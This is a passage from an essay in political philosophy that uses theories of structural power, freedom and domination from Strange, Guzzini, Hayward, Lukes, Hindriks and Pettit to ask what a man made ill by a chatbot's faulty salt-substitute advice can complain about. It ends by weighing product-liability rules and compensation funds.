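One could take his side by arguing that the definitions are too narrow and that the company did exercise power over him. Susan Strange, a British scholar of the world economy, made this kind of argument about countries. Many of her colleagues thought that the United States was losing power because it was doing less to keep the world economy stable. Strange replied that it was unwilling rather than unable to do more, and that decisions in the United States still changed the options of people elsewhere, whether or not anyone meant them to. In *Patterns of power*, a chapter first published in 1996, Strange (2009) warns that her whole argument rests on a much broader definition of power than Western students of politics generally meet.

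In *Structural power*, Guzzini (1993) found that writers used the phrase to mean three different things. Some meant the ability to change the rules under which others bargain, which an AI company uses when it lobbies for a weaker liability law. Susan Strange also meant the unintended effects of powerful agents. Others meant effects that no particular agent produces. For example, markets favour people who can move their money abroad, and a national flag stirs voters in ways that the politicians who wave it do not control.

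Guzzini's example of unintended power is the German central bank, the Bundesbank. It raised interest rates to deal with the inflation that reunification had brought, and the high rates helped set off speculative attacks on the British pound and the Italian lira in September 1992. The Bundesbank was looking after Germany, but other countries had to adapt to what it did. Guzzini borrows the political scientist Pierre Hassner's image of trampled grass, to which it makes no difference whether the elephants above are making love or war.

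Guzzini has a political reason for counting such effects as power. If power includes only what people intend, everything else looks like fate, and nobody can do anything about fate. Calling the effects power reminds people that the Bundesbank could have acted differently. He also rejects foresight as a test, because it gives too much weight to the viewpoint of those who act and too little to that of the people who bear the consequences. But he does not want to call everything power. He would keep the word for what agents can bring about, on purpose or not, and use "governance" for effects that come from shared practices. (This is an unlucky choice of word for AI, where "governance" usually means the rules that people make to control the technology.)

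A single company's unintended effects would therefore belong under power. A case of governance would be one where every company's chatbot recommends potassium salt because they all learned from the same recipe websites. No single company produced that pattern, and Guzzini thinks it is a mistake to look for an individual to blame in such cases. But each company could correct its own chatbot, so it would be too generous to say that the pattern had nothing to do with them.

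Guzzini's scheme seems to let the man in hospital say that the company's power put him there. But Guzzini treats power as necessary for responsibility, not sufficient, so the man may still have no one to blame. The argument about fate is also weaker in his case, because the Bundesbank could have lowered its rates once it saw their effect on the pound, whereas the company could have avoided this fault only by not releasing the new version.

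It is also doubtful whether the wider definition picks out the right cases. Guzzini defines power as a capacity to transform resources in ways that affect social relationships. If this excludes the flu that the train passenger gave a dozen people, it may also exclude the man's illness. If it includes the man's illness, it is hard to see how it could exclude the flu. Guzzini recognises the danger that an agent's power will come to include everything the agent does. Separating agents from shared practices does not remove that danger, since the passenger is an agent. It seems better to keep a narrower definition of power and ask directly what the man can complain about.

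### Hayward and Lukes on structures people made

In their dialogue, the political scientist Clarissa Hayward and Lukes disagree about whether power always belongs to agents. Lukes attributes power to people and organisations that others can hold responsible. Hayward thinks this view hides constraints that people made and could change. Their main example is the housing market in older American cities, which has long disadvantaged poor and black families.

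From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American homes. Less than 2 percent of those mortgages went to African Americans, because the agency rated a property favourably only if its neighbourhood was racially segregated. Hayward and Lukes would both call this power. By 2008, when Hayward was writing, the agency no longer discriminated, but the segregation remained. White families who had bought homes with the agency's help wanted to protect the value of those homes, and their suburbs could set their own taxes and forbid blocks of flats. A couple who move to such a suburb for its schools do not aim to harm anybody, but they and thousands of similar couples leave the city with less tax revenue and a greater need for cheap housing.

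Lukes holds that a landlord who turns away black tenants exercises power, and that officials who could challenge the zoning rules but don't are powerful too. But he would attribute the outcome to structure to the extent that it results from many people's uncoordinated choices. Hayward objects that people create structures like these too, and that legal scholars have already suggested ways to change them, such as limiting what a suburb can decide alone. If students of power ignore these structures, she argues, a defender of the status quo can say that nothing is wrong because no villain intended the outcome.

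She has in mind followers of the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 praised divided cities because people could choose among packages of taxes and services by moving house. This argument implies, rather implausibly, that people in districts with bad schools prefer bad schools. Some people argue similarly that anyone who dislikes one company's chatbot can use another, but switching would do little for the man with kidney disease if every company releases its models under the same rules.

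Lukes replies that people can study and attack a structure without calling it power. He worries about the opposite evasion, in which powerful people blame "the system" for what they chose to do. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials attributed their slow response to constitutional limits. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending food, water and a rescue team. His decision suggests that officials partly decide for themselves how strictly a rule binds them, though it does not prove that the Pentagon was free to send troops.

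An AI company might say that competition forces it to release models early, because a rival would otherwise take its users. A tractor driver makes much the same excuse in the scene from *The Grapes of Wrath* that gives the dialogue its title. He tells a tenant whose house he is about to knock down that if the tenant shoots him, the bank will just send another driver. He may well be right about his own position, but the excuse is less convincing from a large company. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that at least one large company can wait.

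How far Hayward and Lukes disagree depends on who counts as an agent. Lukes attributes power to individual or collective actors who could make a difference "separately or together". If people could change a structure at all, some group of them could change it by cooperating. Lukes can use the word "power" nearly as widely as Hayward does if such a group counts as a collective actor before it has organised. But if only organised groups count, a million voters who have never met are not an actor, and Hayward is right that Lukes's view leaves something out.

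Hayward's approach is more useful to the man in hospital, even if the man agrees with Lukes about the word "power". Nobody could have found the fault, but what happened to him also depended on things that people can change. These include whether doctors have anywhere to report injuries that involve a chatbot, how many people are allowed to receive a new version in its first week, and who pays when nobody could have found a fault. He can complain about any of these without showing that someone exercised power over him.

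### The indifferent dictator

He might also say the chatbot made him less free. Philosophers often think only constraints that somebody imposes intentionally reduce a person's freedom in the political sense. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, argues instead that the relevant constraints are those for which some agent is morally responsible.

Suppose a dictator floods a valley to make a lake for his yacht, and the water cuts the only road between two villages. He did not mean to keep the villagers apart and did not think about whether anyone used the road. But he could easily have asked who lived there, and the villagers are cut off because he did not care enough to do so. If only intentional constraints count, he has taken away none of their freedom, which is hard to believe, because it treats them like people whose road was buried by a landslide.

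Hindriks argues that his view best captures the connection between freedom and respect. It is disrespectful to block someone's way on purpose, or because one could not be bothered to check whether she was there, but there is no disrespect when a landslide blocks it. A person can also be responsible for a constraint without deserving blame for it. For example, a judge who rightly sends a burglar to prison is responsible for his imprisonment, which makes him unfree.

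The view helps with effects that no court would call negligent. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's voice overnight and never asks whether blind users relied on the old one. Some of them can't follow the new voice at their usual speed, and for a month they can't do their jobs properly. The company didn't intend this and may have broken no law. But it could have asked them, so it has restricted what they can do in roughly the way the dictator restricted the villagers.

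The man with kidney disease chose his salt substitute based on a false description, so something did interfere with his choice. The company ran tests, but they could not have found the fault. Since nobody is morally responsible for the fault, the man has lost no freedom in Hindriks's sense, and his case is closer to the landslide. If the company had skipped the relevant tests because kidney patients are few and bring in little money, it would have been an indifferent dictator on a small scale.

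This view has the same awkward result as Lukes's test did with the two drug companies. If a university had already published a way to find the fault and the company had ignored it, the man would have lost some freedom, even though his choice and the false information would have been the same. Hindriks could answer that freedom in this sense depends on how other people treat us, and that the company would have treated the man worse by ignoring the published method. This is a fair answer, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks a person's freedom should depend on what she can do.

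### Domination and accidents

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit offers a complaint that can hold even when nothing has gone wrong. Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will. One agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can interfere more or less as it pleases, with little difficulty or danger to itself, whether or not it ever does. It can interfere by removing an option, penalizing it or misrepresenting it, and a chatbot is well placed to misrepresent people's options to them.

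An unchecked capacity to interfere is therefore enough for domination, but a capacity to do harm by accident is not. Pettit's doorkeeper controls people's choices because he can hinder them "at will", which Pettit contrasts with merely accidental constraints. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he required interference to be more or less intentional, though he allowed for conduct open to a charge of negligence. Without some such condition, a clumsy person would dominate anyone he could accidentally hurt. On the day before the man asked about salt, the company's ability to harm him through the fault in its model was not domination, because the company did not know about the fault and so could not have chosen to harm him through it.

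The company did know about other abilities it had. It could have rewritten the chatbot's instructions that night to recommend one brand of low-salt soup over the others, and he would probably never have noticed. So it may well have dominated him, but his illness was neither a use of that domination nor evidence of it. He would have had the same complaint about being dominated if the chatbot had always given him excellent advice.

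The seriousness of this complaint depends on what restrains the company. Gädeke (2019) argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that if a bare capacity to interfere is enough, Pettit's idea is far too broad to describe domination in society. Almost any stranger in a park could rob somebody, but it would be odd to say that they all dominate one another. Pettit can reply that domination comes in degrees, and that a stranger who would probably go to prison can hardly rob people as he pleases. He also distinguishes a mugger's brief opportunity from control that rests on a lasting imbalance, such as an employer's legal right to dismiss workers at will.

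This reply has the odd implication that people are more exposed to an AI company's will where its influence is hard to notice than in the kind of advice that put the man in hospital. A company that deliberately told kidney patients to eat potassium would risk prosecution and ruin, so it hardly dominates them in that respect. It could influence which soups or politicians they prefer at much less risk, because no single answer would prove that it had done so.

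Pettit also recognises structural domination. In his view, poverty, sexist norms and laws that favour employers dominate people because they make it easy for some agents to control others. By the same reasoning, a law that let companies secretly alter a chatbot's medical advice would help them dominate its users. But Pettit denies that impersonal forces dominate people merely because nobody controls these forces. If they did, he says, people ought to regulate every unchosen shift in their language, as the Académie française tries to do. He would presumably see no domination in the spread of "delve", unless a company could spread such words whenever it liked.

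An accident that dominates nobody can still matter politically. Pettit distinguishes control by others, which makes a choice unfree, from obstacles such as illness or ignorance, which leave a person unable to make the choice. He thinks a free society must restrain people who could control others and must also try to prevent or make up for such obstacles, at least where they affect basic liberties. The man might therefore have a claim on his fellow citizens even if he has none on the company.

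### What the man in hospital can complain about

The user has no good complaint that the company wronged him by making him ill. It tested the chatbot, introduced it carefully and acted as soon as it knew. He can complain that it had too much control over what he read, but so can every other user, including those who stayed well. He might still ask the company to pay his hospital bill because it profits from a product that was likely to hurt somebody eventually. This seems fair, and the company could agree without admitting that it had treated him badly.

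His complaint against the legal arrangements is stronger. If he lives in a European country that keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, he will probably get nothing from the manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive, so he bears the cost of a risk that benefits the company and millions of healthy users. Lawmakers could have chosen a different rule. Since 1988 the United States has taxed each dose of certain vaccines to compensate people injured by them, who do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A small levy on AI companies could pay for a similar fund.

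This rule does not necessarily wrong him just because another was possible. Pettit suggests what he calls the tough-luck test for such decisions. Every law disappoints somebody, and the test is whether those people have reason to see their loss as tough luck rather than the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. They do if they share equally with everyone else in controlling the lawmakers.

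Suppose a parliament kept the defence after listening to patients as well as companies, because it feared that useful medical software would otherwise never reach the public. The man could still think it made a mistake, but it would have considered his interests before deciding against him. He has a much stronger grievance if companies drafted the rule and nobody consulted patients, or if there is no rule because no one got round to making one. In either case, the legislature may have shown the same indifference that Hindriks attributes to a dictator.

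To have a complaint against society, the man should have to name a feasible change that would have helped him and that those in charge had reason to consider. Otherwise nearly every victim of an accident would have a complaint, because people can nearly always imagine better arrangements. A rule requiring gradual release would not have helped him, because the company had already released the chatbot gradually. A system for reporting injuries might have helped if another hospital had seen a similar case a month earlier. Compensation would have helped whatever the cause of the fault. If his country already had a good reporting system and a fund that paid him promptly, he would have no reasonable complaint about his illness against the company or the country's arrangements, and it would be right to call the illness bad luck.
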